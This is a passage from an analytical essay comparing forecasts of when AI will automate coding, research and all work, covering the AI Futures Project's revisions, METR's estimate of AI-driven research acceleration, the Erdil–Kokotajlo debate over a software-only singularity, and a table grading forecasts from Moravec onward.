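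The AI Futures Project soon moved its dates earlier. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR's enlarged task set and several new systems showed faster growth, so both shortened their estimates of the doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon that an automated coder needs at 80% success from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings his forecast forward by about six months. The required horizon was always a guess, and he lowered it in the same update that shortened the doubling time, so both changes made his forecast earlier.

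*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) also compared the group's quantitative predictions with events, and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to about 75% in July. Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data center construction. On the group's own estimate, AI's speedup of research was only 17% of what the scenario predicted for that date.

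That was the figure that changed most dramatically. On November 5, 2026, according to a reference list in The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*, METR published an independent assessment of how much research had accelerated at Anthropic. As Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They converted this to a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI, which fits the arithmetic if the 80% applies on a logarithmic scale:

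$$2^{0.8} \approx 1.7.$$

Staff would have to become much more than 1.7 times as productive to speed up overall progress 1.7-fold, because research also depends on computing for experiments. If labor and computing contributed equally, staff would have to become 1.7<sup>2</sup>, or about 2.9, times as productive.

Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%. The new estimate put research acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The update's forecasters all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slowed development. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median for that milestone had been 2031.

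They reached the new date in several ways. In one, they kept only the runs of their model that matched the 1.7-fold speedup. Those runs had a median of February 2027, or somewhat later if they also had to match a 1.2-fold speedup in May. Extrapolating the recent improvement in research taste gave July or September 2027, and extrapolating the self-reported productivity gains of AI company staff gave mid-2028.

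Discarding runs that don't fit a surprising observation is reasonable, but when the surviving runs are ones that Lifland and colleagues had thought very unlikely, the model itself may be wrong. They had not settled on an explanation of where it went wrong. The observation is also uncertain. METR said it would not be surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold, and at 1.3-fold, the same conversion attributes a speedup of only about 1.2-fold to AI. The number of different extrapolations makes the confirmation look stronger than it is, because several rely on information from Anthropic or on staff reports, and the developers in METR's 2025 trial badly misjudged how much AI helped them.

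In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought the group had moved in the right direction but too far. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also complained that people should have made a large part of this change months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing their internal pace.

Forecasters should respond to evidence, so frequent revision isn't a fault in itself. But the two largest revisions both concerned how much AI would speed up research before it could do all of the research itself. The group cut its estimate of this speedup in December 2025. Eleven months later, METR's estimate was above even the scenario the group had backed away from. A plain extrapolation of time horizons avoids this problem by leaving the speedup out, but it will underestimate the pace of progress if the speedup is real.

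### Why Erdil expects a longer wait

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. He discussed the reasons with Kokotajlo in a conversation recorded by Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. They disagreed mainly about a *software-only singularity*, in which AI keeps improving itself rapidly on a roughly fixed stock of chips and data, perhaps making ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gave this a 10 to 20% chance in the next three years because he thought the evidence was insufficient, while Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%.

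GATE's equation for software helps to show what they disagree about. Suppose AI does all the research and the stock of chips is fixed. Each doubling of software efficiency then lets the same chips do twice as much research, so research effort rises in proportion to *S*. Putting *S* in place of *I* gives

$$g_S = \theta \, S^{\lambda - \phi}.$$

Each improvement makes the next one come faster if λ is larger than φ, and progress slows down if λ is smaller. Davidson estimates that each doubling of research effort yields 1.25 doublings of efficiency, which corresponds to λ being 1.25 times φ, so progress would accelerate.

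But this version leaves out experiments. If researchers must test their ideas on large training runs, a fixed stock of chips limits how fast even a huge number of AI researchers can learn. The AI Futures Model includes that limit, and in December 2025 its median case supported Erdil's view. With improvements in research taste alone, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the one before. Doublings got faster in only 38% of the model's runs.

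METR's finding at Anthropic doesn't settle the matter, because Anthropic's supply of chips is growing. A company can make progress 1.7 times as fast with AI's help and still depend on that growth. Kokotajlo answered that companies are close to automating the entire research process, and that weaknesses such as AI's need for enormous amounts of data would disappear fairly quickly once they did.

Erdil predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would be able to beat any video game on the large online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

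### How the forecasts compare

The next table lists forecasts made decades ahead first, followed by those with targets about ten years away or less. Brain-based forecasts of hardware and of AI have separate rows because they are different claims.

| Forecast | Year made | Method | Predicted date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Made decades ahead* | | | | |
| Moravec: humanlike machine, given an effort like the weapons laboratories' | Late 1970s | Brain's computing | Late 1990s | Did not happen, but nobody made the effort |
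| Moravec: human equivalence | 1988 | Brain's computing | 2028 | Open |
| Moravec: $1,000 of hardware matches his brain estimate | 1998 | Chip prices | By about 2030 | Happened by 2022 |
| Bostrom: supercomputer reaches 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second | 1998 | Supercomputer speeds | 2015 to 2024 | Happened by 2020 |
| Kurzweil and Legg: AGI | About 2000 | Brain's computing | Late 2020s | Open |
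| Grace's survey: HLMI | 2016 | Expert opinion | 2061 | Open |
| Cotra: transformative AI | 2020 | Training compute, based on the brain | 2050 | Open, but effective compute has grown much faster than assumed |
| Davidson: full automation | 2023 | As Cotra, with AI speeding up research | About 2040 | Open; about 2034 with measured growth rates |
| Grace's survey: famous open mathematics problem | 2023 | Expert opinion on one task | 2050 | Happened in September 2026 |
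| Patel's guest Erdil: full automation | 2026 | Judgment | 2040 | Open |
| *Made about ten years ahead or less* | | | | |
| Muehlhauser: no HLMI within ten years | 2016 | List of missing abilities, among other reasons | After 2026 | Correct |
| *GATE*: AGI | 2025 | Training compute, based on the brain, in a model of the economy | 2034 | Open |
| Kwa and colleagues: one-month time horizon | 2025 | Time-horizon trend | Mid-2028 to mid-2031 | Open, but growth has beaten the trend |
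| *AI 2027* model: superhuman coder | 2025 | Time horizons and research speedup | January 2027 to September 2028 | Open |
| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*: automated coder | 2025 | Effective compute, set by time horizons | About 2030 (Kokotajlo), 2032 (Lifland) | Open; both have since moved earlier |
| Lifland and colleagues: superhuman AI researcher | 2026 | Mainly the measured research speedup | 2027 | Open |

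The hardware method has clearly succeeded only at predicting hardware. Its predictions of AI are still open, except for Moravec's from the 1970s, which depended on a project that nobody attempted. The computing power for that project arrived roughly on time, since the fastest computer in 1997 already exceeded the 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second that he then thought necessary, but nobody had built a humanlike machine.

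The older brain-based forecasts will prove more accurate than the newer ones if AGI arrives in 2030, but less accurate if it arrives in 2045. In the 2030 case, the date Moravec predicted in 1988 will be two years early, which would be remarkable for a forecast made 42 years earlier. Davidson's date will be ten years late, Cotra's 20 and the 2016 survey's 31. In the 2045 case, Moravec's date will be 17 years early, Cotra's and Davidson's will each be off by five years, and the survey's will be 16 years late.

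Moravec's date could turn out to be correct even if his reasoning was wrong. He was counting on cheap computers, and developers' much larger budgets could make up for something he underestimated.

The long-range forecasts also do not test the hardware method against task milestones, the current alternative. In 1988 the alternative to a brain estimate was somebody's opinion, so forecasts from that time can show at most that the hardware method did better than opinion. METR published its task trend only in 2025, so no forecast based on it can yet be checked against decades of results.

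Capability forecasts can already be checked over short periods, and they have erred in both directions. METR's 2025 trend was too slow, and *AI 2027* was too fast on most of its numbers. Brain-based forecasts have offered less to check over the same few years, because an estimate of the brain's computing power doesn't predict what AI will be able to do in a particular month.

The table also contains fewer independent forecasts than rows. Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg all compared the brain's speed with falling computer prices, so if one of them is right, the others probably will be too. Cotra, Davidson and Epoch AI share a method, and the AI Futures Project borrowed parts of it. A decade of fast or slow progress would make all the forecasts in a group look more accurate or less accurate together.

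People are also more likely to remember forecasts that now look good. Moravec's 1988 forecast appears in most histories of the subject, but few include what he predicted in the 1970s using much the same method. A fair test would start with a complete list of what people predicted at the time, including the hardware forecasts that failed and were forgotten.

The forecasts are also for different milestones. An automated coder could exist years before a machine that can do every job, so its date should be earlier even if forecasters agree on how fast AI is improving. If AI automates its own research in 2027 but most people's work changes little until the 2040s, Lifland and colleagues could be right about their milestone and Erdil about his.
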